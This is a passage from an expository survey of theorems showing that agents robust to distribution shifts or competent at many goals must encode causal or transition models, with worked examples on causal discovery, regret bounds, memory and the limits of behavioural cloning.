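P(v | causes; σ) = Σ P(v′ | causes), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v

If f is constant, the intervention is do(V = v). But f can also move an object two metres to the left, or swap 0 and 1, and then the variable still responds to its causes. Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Someone flips a coin, then throws a six-sided die if it lands heads and a twelve-sided die if it lands tails. Adding one to every result, with 12 becoming 1, is a local intervention, and the result still depends on the coin.

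Richens and Everitt restrict themselves to such rules because specifying a more general intervention can require knowing the causal structure in advance. For example, an intervention that makes Y depend on X is impossible if Y causes X, because the graph would then contain a loop. Specifying that intervention therefore requires knowing the direction of the arrow, which the theorem is supposed to show the agent's behaviour reveals.

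A mixture of local interventions applies each one with a given probability. For example, adding random noise to a sensor reading is a mixture of small shifts. An even mixture of do(heads) and do(tails) can make a coin that always lands heads into a fair one, which no single local intervention can do. Mixtures can give the variables any joint distribution.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the task. The first is that the task is unmediated, meaning that the decision affects the utility directly and never by changing another variable that affects it. Classification is unmediated because guessing a label doesn't change the label. The second is domain dependence, meaning that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. There must be at least two distributions such that a policy that is optimal for one is not optimal for the other. This excludes the trivial regulator. If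 the hospital's only goal is recovery, treating is best for every patient, so domain dependence fails. It holds in the version with a side effect as bad as losing 0.2 recoveries, because the best policy there depends on how many patients are severe.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about such tasks:

| | Given | One can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | The optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions | The exact causal graph and joint probabilities of all variables that affect the utility |
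| Theorem 2 | A policy with regret of at most δ under every such mixture | An approximate causal model, with errors that grow linearly in δ when δ is small |
| Theorem 3 | A causal model with errors of at most ε in its probabilities | Policies whose regret grows linearly in ε when ε is small |

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments that satisfy the assumptions. The variables that "affect the utility" include those that matter only because the agent observes them, such as a harmless symptom that indicates a disease. Theorem 3 is the converse of the first two, and its exact version was already known. It also covers more, because one causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function defined on the same variables.

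Earlier work had studied which causal knowledge a learner needs to transfer results from one environment to another, but only for learners whose assumptions are all about the causal graph. Richens and Everitt argue that it would be circular to use this work to show that agents need causal models, because deep learning relies on many other built-in tendencies. Their own proof avoids the problem because it relies only on the agent's behavior. The result doesn't follow from the causal hierarchy theorem, since that theorem doesn't address how much an agent needs to know to act well.

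### How choices reveal the model

Suppose an agent guesses whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An outsider wants to find q, the probability that Y equals 1. The outsider masks the agent's other inputs, so the agent knows only which intervention is in force.

If the agent guesses 1, q must be at least one half. To find the exact value, the outsider mixes in do(Y = 0). The original mechanism now operates a share r of the time, and the outsider forces Y to 0 the rest of the time. Y then equals 1 with probability r × q, and an optimal agent guesses 1 only while this is above one half. For q = 0.8, its guesses look like this:

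| Share of the time the original mechanism operates (r) | Probability that Y = 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's guess switches when the original mechanism operates 62.5% of the time. The outsider can compute q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 from this switching point, although the agent never reports a probability. If the agent initially guesses 0, the outsider mixes in do(Y = 1) instead.

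The same method works for other utilities. Let A be the advantage of the agent's original choice under the original mechanism, and B the advantage of the other choice under the forced value. The agent switches at r = B/(A + B). In the guessing task, A is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B is 1, so r is again 1/1.6 = 0.625. An outsider who knows the utility function knows B, so they can solve for A.

To find out whether another variable X causes Y, the outsider repeats the procedure under do(X = 0) and do(X = 1). Suppose X is a fair coin, and Y is 1 with probability 0.7 if X = 0 and 0.9 if X = 1, which averages to 0.8. In a rival environment the arrow runs the other way. There, Y comes first and is 1 with probability 0.8, and X is then 1 with probability 0.5625 if Y = 1 and 0.25 if Y = 0. Both environments produce exactly the same observational data, but an optimal agent behaves differently in them:

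| Intervention on X | Switch if X causes Y | Switch if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| None | r = 0.625 | r = 0.625 |
| do(X = 0) | r = 0.714 | r = 0.625 |
| do(X = 1) | r = 0.556 | r = 0.625 |

If the switch moves, X affects Y, and its new positions give the two probabilities (0.5/0.714 = 0.7 and 0.5/0.556 = 0.9).

The outsider can now work backwards to x, the probability that X = 1. With no intervention on X, the overall probability of Y = 1 is 0.8, so 0.7(1 − x) + 0.9x = 0.8, which gives x = 0.5. The general proof likewise starts with the variables that enter the utility function directly, then recovers their causes, then the causes of those. At each step, the only unknown is the probability of the newest variable. To tell direct causes from indirect ones, the outsider fixes all variables outside the chain under study and changes one at a time.

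In the rival environment, X has no effect on Y and the agent uses it only as a clue, so the outsider has to leave X unmasked. They apply do(Y = 1) with probability r and otherwise set Y to 0 and X to 1, then see what the agent guesses when it observes X = 1. The guess switches at r = 0.64, because the two explanations of X = 1 are then equally likely (0.64 × 0.5625 = 0.36). From this switching point, the outsider can calculate the probability that Y = 1 produces X = 1, which is 0.5625.

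Richens and Everitt find it surprising that the outsider can recover a causal model this way. Ordinary methods of causal discovery measure the responses of many variables to an intervention. Here the outsider measures only the agent's decision, yet can recover even the relations between variables that neither of them ever observes. The policy encodes this model, but the agent need not represent it internally.

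### Imperfect agents

No trained agent is optimal, so Theorem 2 matters more in practice. In the guessing task with q = 0.8, guessing 1 at r = 0.6 is a mistake, but the regret is only 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. An agent whose regret may reach 0.05 can switch anywhere between r = 0.594 and r = 0.656, so the outsider's estimate of q will fall between 0.76 and 0.84. If its regret may reach 0.10, the estimate will fall between 0.73 and 0.89, so doubling the regret limit roughly doubles the largest possible error.

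Regret can also make the outsider miss arrows. In the environment where X causes Y, the outsider has to tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.9. With regret of up to 0.05, the error margins around the two estimates never overlap, so the outsider always finds the arrow. With regret of up to 0.10, they can overlap, and Richens and Everitt's procedure then leaves the arrow out. They prove that the procedure never includes a false arrow and that, for small δ, any arrow it misses has an effect about the size of δ. If δ is large enough, the agent can guess at random, and its choices then give the outsider no information about the arrows.

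An outsider who doesn't know the agent's regret learns only what the agent's choices imply about the environment, which may be false. If q is 0.6 but the agent acts as if it were 0.8, the agent will switch at r = 0.625 and the outsider will compute q = 0.8. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, suggests reading off a suboptimal agent's causal beliefs, which could show, for example, which parts of its environment it considers safe to manipulate.

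Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, X and Y. The utility function, the probabilities and whether X caused Y or Y caused X were all random. The procedure used the utility function and the agent's decisions under various interventions to infer the causal direction and the joint probabilities. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

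This is good evidence that the procedure works even on fairly sloppy agents, at least in tiny environments. It doesn't tell us about trained networks, because the procedure extracted knowledge that Richens and Everitt had built into the simulated agent. They computed the optimal policy from each environment's true probabilities, then had the agent choose at random whenever the worse option fell within the regret bound.

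### A hidden problem in transfer learning

In transfer learning, engineers train a system on data from source environments and use it in target environments, for which they have less data or none. Suppose a learning algorithm could produce a low-regret policy for every target that local interventions can create. By Theorem 2, those policies determine an approximate causal model. Since the algorithm derives the policies from its training data, the data must determine the model too. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning implicitly involves causal discovery, and that limits on what can be learned about causes from data also limit transfer.

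The two environments in the last table illustrate this limit. An algorithm trained on pairs of X and Y gets the same data from either one. Now suppose that in the target environment someone sets X to 0 and also forces Y to 0 in 35% of cases. If X causes Y, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, so the best guess for Y is 0. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so the best guess is 1. The algorithm can't make the best guess in both cases, no matter how many pairs it trains on or how large its network is.

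Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled examples from the target environments, which show X but not Y, can in principle reveal the causal direction. An intervention that sets Y to 0 lowers the frequency of X = 1 from 0.5 to 0.25 if Y causes X, but doesn't change it if X causes Y. Assumptions about the form of the causal relations can also settle the direction. Without such data or assumptions, the result is an impossibility proof.

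A policy without a causal model can still succeed on some particular shifts, even though it can't succeed on all of them. In both of these environments, the best guess is 1 in the training data and remains 1 if someone only sets X, so an engineer who expects no other changes can ignore the direction of the arrow.

Richens and Everitt also argue that training an agent to do well across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, because it cannot generalise without one. They add that, despite this incentive, the agent won't learn the model or generalise if the training data don't identify the model.

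### How demanding the assumptions are

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable that matters, including variables the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where a treatment has cured some of the patients' diseases and caused side effects, none of which the doctor sees directly. To stratify these patients by risk without first making random decisions and watching the results, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need to have learned the same things. The example is convincing for this one change of ward, but no doctor has what the theorem requires, which is equal skill under every conceivable change to every disease and symptom, in every combination and proportion.

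The number of interventions also matters when applying the proof to a real system. Richens and Everitt hope that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, and so learn from systems that are now opaque. Their procedure needs a list of the relevant variables and the exact utility function, neither of which comes with a trained network. It may also need very many queries. With thirty variables of two values each, there are over 500 million ways to fix the other 29 while studying one. Ceriscioli and Mohan calculate that the running time of their version grows exponentially with the number of variables if nothing about the graph is known in advance.

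Another objection is that the proof gives the agent a description of the intervention, such as "X has been set to 0", whereas real agents usually have to notice for themselves that something has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that being told is the easier case. An agent that can adapt to a shift without being told about it could also adapt if told, by ignoring the message. Adapting without being told therefore requires all the knowledge that adapting when told requires.

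The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. In the guessing task, an agent with masked inputs that isn't told the intervention must behave the same way under do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1). Its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two, so it fails the condition whatever it knows about causes. In effect, the theorem covers agents that are told of the shift or have enough data from the new environment to infer it.

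Inferring the shift is difficult even for an agent that has a causal model. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe a planner that starts with a correct causal model and continually estimates both the environment's state and the intervention that altered it. They prove that standard planning methods still apply to this combined estimate. But different interventions can have the same result. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. This planner illustrates Theorem 3, that a causal model is sufficient for adapting, but it is not evidence that one is necessary.

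The proof doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its policy for each environment, so the agent could use data from the new environment. Richens and Everitt mention a doctor who adapts by trial and error. Suppose a simple program tries both treatments in each new ward, keeps whichever works better, and forgets everything when it moves on. An outsider who recorded its final choices across all possible wards could work out the causal model. But the program never has this model at any one time, because it learns only what it needs for the current ward. The conclusion that an agent "must have learned" a causal model therefore applies to agents that adapt without retraining, the case Richens and Everitt concentrate on.

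The restriction to "almost all" environments seems less serious. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero. They are environments in which a variable has no influence on expected utility, for instance because it changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility can ignore such a variable, so we can't learn about the variable from the agent's choices. People do build exact symmetries into games and software, so exceptions may be more common there than among randomly drawn environments. In an environment close to an exception, the agent's choices reflect the variable only if the agent's regret is very low.

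### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes robots, game players and nearly all of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli writes that this assumption limits the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

It also excludes the hospital, because treatment affects the utility by changing whether the patient recovers. One could remove recovery as a separate variable by defining the utility of treating a severe patient as the recovery rate of treated severe patients, and likewise for the other cases. But the outsider in the proof knows the utility function, so they would know from the start how well the treatment works. They could learn only how common severe cases are from the agent's choices.

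Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to tasks in which actions change the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension. An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrates it with a small example. The agent's decision affects B, B affects A, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches A. The outsider sets B to 0, which cuts the decision's influence on A, and then mixes in do(A = 1) as before. The agent switches its decision when the original mechanism operates 5/7 of the time, so A equals 0 with probability 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. With B set to 1, that probability is 0.1, so B is a cause of A.

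The procedure recovers how B affects A, but not how the decision affects B. The workshop paper assumes that the outsider already knows which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. This is a strong assumption for the hospital, because recovery is a direct effect of treatment and the engineer wants to know its probabilities.

The hospital fails another of that paper's conditions, that no action is best for every value of the other variables in the utility function. For a given outcome, recovery or not, it is always better not to have treated the patient, because this avoids the side effect. Ceriscioli and Mohan's lawn sprinkler example seems to have the same problem if the utility is a reward for wet grass minus a fixed penalty for each use.

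Sequences of decisions are more favourable in one respect, because the outsider needs to know only an action's effects within its own step and can recover its effects on the next. Ceriscioli and Mohan show this for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only part of a state that changes from one step to the next. They take two successive steps, treat the earlier action as another variable, and query the agent about the later action. The recovered effects form a transition model, and the procedure also recovers the graph of which parts of the state affect which.

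The agent's policy for the later step has to be optimal for that step's reward, whereas agents in such processes normally maximise total reward over many steps. The causal relations also have to stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system. Data from two successive days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, because the soil is already saturated. That conclusion would be wrong in the dry season.

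An outsider can learn enough from one robust agent to compute good policies for other agents in the same environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan get this result by treating the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables governed by fixed policies. All of these workshop results are for optimal agents, but they say they are working on a version for agents with some regret, which would be the counterpart of Theorem 2.

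### Agents that are robust to only a few shifts

Real systems are robust to some changes and not to others, so they may have learned only part of the causal model. How much of the model they need depends on which changes they must handle, and it can be very little.

Suppose the guessing agent is reliable at only two mixtures. It guesses 1 when the original mechanism operates 70% of the time and 0 when it operates 60% of the time. An outsider can conclude that q is between 0.71 and 0.83. Each further mixture that the agent handles correctly can narrow the range a little. If the agent has never faced an intervention on X, its choices are compatible with X causing Y, with Y causing X, and with no relation between them. A two-row table listing the guess for each mixture would do just as well without being a causal model.

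The hospital with a side effect of 0.2 is similar. An agent that adapts only to the share of severe cases has a single switching point, at 50%, which determines only the average of the two treatment effects. The actual effects are 0.3 and 0.1, but the agent would behave identically if they were 0.4 and 0. If only the mix of patients ever changes, the agent doesn't need to know which pair is correct.

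Richens and Everitt leave for future work the question of which smaller sets of shifts would still reveal the whole model. Until that is answered, their theorem doesn't establish the minimum causal knowledge needed by an agent that is robust to only an ordinary range of shifts.

Training also tends to produce a different kind of robustness from the one in the theorem, which bounds the regret under each shift separately. Engineers usually minimise the average loss over the training environments. If interventions on X make up 1% of those environments, having the arrow between X and Y backwards adds almost nothing to the average loss, so an agent can make that mistake and still score well.

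## The proofs that pursuing many goals requires a model of what actions do

The theorem of Richens and Everitt covers agents that adapt to changed environments. Many agents instead take on different tasks in one environment, like a household robot that gets a new instruction every hour in the same house. In a well-known argument that such agents can do without a model, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model ("Intelligence without representation", 1991). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, in agents that never learn an explicit representation of the world. A thermostat, for example, doesn't need to predict the room's temperature because it can measure it again a minute later, and a fresh measurement can't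 be out of date the way a stored model can.

Richens and colleagues grant that later work has largely supported Brooks. Engineers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks using model-free methods, which train a policy without giving it an explicit transition model. But Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent is good enough at enough goals, its policy encodes a transition model anyway. They call this a world model, as is usual in reinforcement learning, but others use the term much more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists learned simulators and video generators among its meanings and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world, which would leave little to prove.

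### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem's environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each next state s′. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent receives a goal and tries to achieve it, and there is no reward.

The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an "or" can join several sequences into one goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either make several repairs in order, getting the right result each time, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

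An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines each transition probability to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

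This gives the following limits:

| Transition probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 201 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 801 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Making goals about four times as deep halves the error. Even an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate must encode the probability accurately, provided it achieves that rate on deep enough goals. The bound is weaker for rare events. If an event occurs 1% of the time, an estimate anywhere from 0 to 3% is compatible with perfect performance at depth 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

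### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

The proof resembles the guessing game in the previous section, except that the outsider now varies the goal instead of the environment. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The outsider sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and have at most k of its next ten pushes open the door, or turn right now and have more than k of them open it. The robot can always get back to the closed door for another push, so its first turn is the only choice that affects its chances.

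| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7, the median number of openings. An outsider who sees only this switch can conclude that each push opens the door with a probability between 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at k = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. Each push counts as two sub-goals, making the attempt and getting the result. The first turn counts as one more, so a hundred pushes correspond to a depth of 201.

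A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5 and ten pushes, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Richens and colleagues show that for small δ and large n the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n, which is better than the general bound.

The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at every goal up to some depth, but its proof uses only a small family of goals like this one. These goals are still strange. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 different sequences of openings and failures, and the outsider's goal lists every sequence and pairs each with a left or right turn.

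Brooks's strategy fails on the first turn because the robot has to commit itself before the first push, when it has nothing to observe. A robot that only had to get through the door could keep pushing until it opened, without knowing any probability. If the robot here could practise on the door beforehand, it would not need to know the probability in advance, but it would have to remember what it learned.

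Brooks could still accept the theorem. His claim was about representation, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. But the theorem does undermine a hope that people attached to Brooks's view, namely that model-free training might avoid the difficulty of learning how an environment works. Training agents as general as the theorem assumes must be at least as hard as learning an accurate transition model.

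### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The procedure offered them a choice between getting one result several times running and failing to get it several times running, and it varied the length of one of the runs until the agent's choice switched. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of experience:

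| Maximum goal depth in the queries | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth and with every amount of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret within 0.04.

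Asking about goals deeper than 50 barely helped, probably because the agents' own knowledge of the environment was imprecise. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03. This explanation fits another result from Richens and colleagues, that if an agent acts consistently with its own model, the full procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong.

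But all the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one learned a transition model and planned with it, so the procedure extracted knowledge that was there by design, as in Richens and Everitt's experiment. The results are good evidence that extraction can work on agents that fall well short of the theorem's assumptions, but they are not evidence that model-free training produces a transition model.

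### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound is useless at depth 1, where an agent pursues only goals that its next action will settle. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better, because even a perfect policy for such goals places no limits on any individual transition probability.

The reason is that for any environment, we can construct a second one in which the agent's action makes no difference 99% of the time and works as in the original the other 1%. In both environments, the same action gives the best chance of reaching any given state at the next step. A perfect agent therefore behaves identically in both, though almost all the probabilities may differ. Its choices show only which action is better for which immediate goal. A hospital policy aimed only at each patient's recovery needs no more information than that.

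Even an agent that only looks one step ahead may have to encode probabilities if its goals require it to weigh them against something. In the hospital example with a side effect, the policy made a single decision per patient, but an outsider could still work out how much the treatment helped because the policy had to weigh the benefit against a harm of known size. Similarly, a robot that pushes a door repeatedly has to compare the number of openings with k. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) builds such a comparison into the goal by asking the agent to choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent always chooses correctly, ten evenly spaced lotteries are enough to estimate the event's probability with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

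### A transition model leaves some causal questions open

Nayebi points out that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, do(A = a), we can use the recovered transition probabilities to answer questions at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. We generally can't use them to answer counterfactual questions. For example, the two hospital populations from the first section have the same recovery rates, although the treatment harms patients in only one of them. An agent that pursues goals about recovery has no reason to behave differently in the two populations, so we can't tell from its policy which one it is in.

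Some questions about interventions also remain open. Richens and colleagues consider a state made up of two variables, X and Y, that take their values at the same moment. Suppose some action produces these combinations:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

These are the probabilities from the previous section's guessing task, where X might cause Y or Y might cause X. An agent that knows all four numbers for every state and action can plan optimally for any goal, because a goal specifies only which states to reach and which actions to take. Its plans don't depend on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The causal direction would matter if somebody else forced X to 0, because Y would then equal 1 with probability 0.7 if X causes Y and 0.8 if Y causes X.

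Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The example proves that an agent can be competent at pursuing goals without having learned the direction of causation. It is less obvious that agents that adapt to new environments need everything goal-pursuing agents need, because the 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which actions change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension of the theorem to sequences of decisions supports the conclusion better, because their procedure recovers both a transition model and the causal graph within it.

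How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If one of its actions sets X and nothing else, the transition model already includes the effect of X on Y. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly which causal facts a goal-pursuing agent has to know.

### Agents that randomise

The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent always takes the same action when it has the same goal in the same situation. But many trained policies choose at random, with some actions more likely than others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that these policies also encode transition probabilities, provided δ is below one half.

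The door example shows why such a limit is necessary. A robot that chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin will satisfy the either-or goal half the time, whatever k is and however sticky the door. Since no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time, the robot's failure rate on these goals never exceeds 0.5, even though it encodes nothing about the door. The claim that even a very unreliable agent must encode an accurate model therefore holds only for agents that don't randomise.

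The guarantee is also weaker for randomising agents. For P = 0.5 at depth 201, the largest possible error rises from 0.05 to about 0.07 if δ = 0, and from 0.06 to about 0.12 if δ = 0.4. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a randomised method can work with less number theory than a deterministic one.

Cifuentes also requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals. The number of possible goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. In Cifuentes's version, the agent has to handle only goals that join two sequences with an "or", and the number of these grows singly exponentially. The error also falls faster, in proportion to log n / n.

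### Agents that are good on average

Nayebi relaxes the theorem in another way, replacing the limit on the failure rate for every goal with a limit on the average failure rate over all transitions and all values of k. The policy may also randomise. The average error in the recovered model then has two main parts. One shrinks as 1/√n, but the other is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink with depth. The second part remains because an agent with an average regret of 0.02 could be completely wrong about 2% of transitions.

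Low average regret can be misleading, though. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" makes a mistake only when k is below the median number of successes, which happens for about 5% of goals on average. Its average regret is therefore at most about 0.05, or about 0.001 in an environment with 1,000 states, even though it has no information about where its actions lead. Nayebi's theorem still holds for this agent, because an outsider who concludes that every transition probability is zero will also be off by only 0.05 or 0.001 on average. But average regret is evidence of a useful model only when it is well below one divided by the number of states.

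### Agents that must work out where they are

An agent that doesn't see the full state may have to rely on memory. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partially observed environments, though according to Nayebi the goals still have to be fully observed. Nayebi also mentions work by Harwood and colleagues (2026) that recovers models explicitly, but in fully observed settings. Nayebi's own result concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. If an agent's memory is the same after both, it has to bet the same way and will do badly in at least one case. An agent with low regret must therefore remember the difference, provided its goals test it often enough.

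Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, apply similar reasoning to agents that move between environments. The agent in the 2024 theorem gets a description of the intervention, but these agents get no label and must infer which environment they are in from what happens. Suppose good behaviour leads to the same state in two environments, but the right actions there in one are wrong in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent close to optimal in both must have different distributions of memory contents when it reaches that state. For example, suppose the agent always reaches the state, future rewards count in full, a wrong action there lowers the total reward by at least 0.5, and the agent comes within 0.05 of the best possible total. The two distributions must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

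They illustrate this with a small grid. The agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end, as its goal specifies. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent, with eight runs each. For four of them, they also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the network's activations at the fork if the actions were swapped:

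| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit to the fork | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Sees a short window of recent steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, past states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, past states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but gets the label | 1.00 | | |
| Recurrent network that gets the label | 0.78 | | |

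The agents with memory learned to try one direction, see which way they moved, and correct themselves if necessary. Information about the swap appeared in their activations only after that first try.

Memory matters less than the success rates suggest. Picking an arm at random and sticking with it would succeed half the time, so the score of 0.19 mostly reflects failed training. Yamin and colleagues attribute the failure to contradictory training signals at the fork, which left the agent unable to settle on an arm. The recurrent network did no better with the label than without it, so its shortfall probably came from training too.

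Remembering which environment one is in takes much less information than a transition model. At the fork, a single bit is enough. Yamin and colleagues prove that an outsider can also decode local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory is sufficient to predict the values of extra goals that each test what happens one step ahead. The proof relies mostly on this assumption, because the value of such a goal is an average over the possible next states. In the grid, a decoder that used the memory of the recurrent network with past states mispredicted 17% of moves from the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

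### How far real agents meet the assumptions

The requirement that an agent can get from any state to any other rules out environments where some changes can't be undone. A robot that breaks a vase can't return to the state where the vase was whole, and a hospital can't repeat a treatment on a patient who has died. The proof depends on this requirement because the either-or goals need many attempts from exactly the same state.

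The competence assumption is also hard to meet because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent completes each sub-goal 95% as often as the best policy would, and that these ratios multiply. At depth 20, it succeeds only 36% as often as the best policy. Deeper goals tighten the bound on the model's error, but the rising failure rate loosens it. For a transition probability of 0.5, the bound is tightest at a depth of about 20, where it is 0.27. If the agent achieves 99% on each sub-goal, the tightest bound is 0.12, at a depth of about 100. The proof guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model only for agents whose failure rate stays below some fixed limit as goals get deeper.

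Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that some agents can't keep to such a limit. For any suboptimal policy and any δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a goal on which the policy's failure rate exceeds δ. The proof covers deterministic policies whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. A robot with such a policy can't count how many times it has pushed a door, so it is poorly suited to long goals anyway. The result leaves open whether an agent with memory could do better.

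Lu and colleagues respond by assessing one transition at a time. An agent may know exactly what happens when it logs in to a website and be wrong about much else, which is good enough for many tasks. If it has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals that isolate a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.04 by their bound at n = 50. But their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent is right about an environment that somebody already understands.

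Some trained agents accept new goals in the formal language that the 2025 theorem uses, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying their procedure on these agents. They also acknowledge that when an agent can't feasibly learn an accurate model, it cannot be guaranteed to achieve long goals and will have to learn some of what it needs as it goes along.

Many policies pursue only one objective. In an environment like the one in the experiment, a deterministic policy for a single objective is a list of 20 choices among five actions, or about 46 bits. The transition model can have up to 400 independent probabilities. The policy may rule out some models, but it cannot come close to determining all these probabilities. An agent trained for a single job can therefore do it perfectly while encoding very little about what its actions do.

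## Experiments in which imitators learn the wrong cue

Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's recorded actions, is often the easiest way to get a policy for a single job. The training ignores the results of those actions, and the clone only has to do what the expert would do, so it seems not to need a causal model.

A clone learns from situations the expert got into, but it has to act in situations its own actions create. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake in one frame in 1,000 as long as its surroundings resemble the recordings. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it will be wrong in an average of 0.1 frames over a 100-frame drive. But if its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it is wrong from then on, the average is 4.9 frames. Over 200 frames the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many for a drive twice as long. *Feedback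 in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the general result. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, a clone's total error can grow as T²ε, while the total error of a policy that can recover from its mistakes grows only in proportion to Tε.

### The brake light

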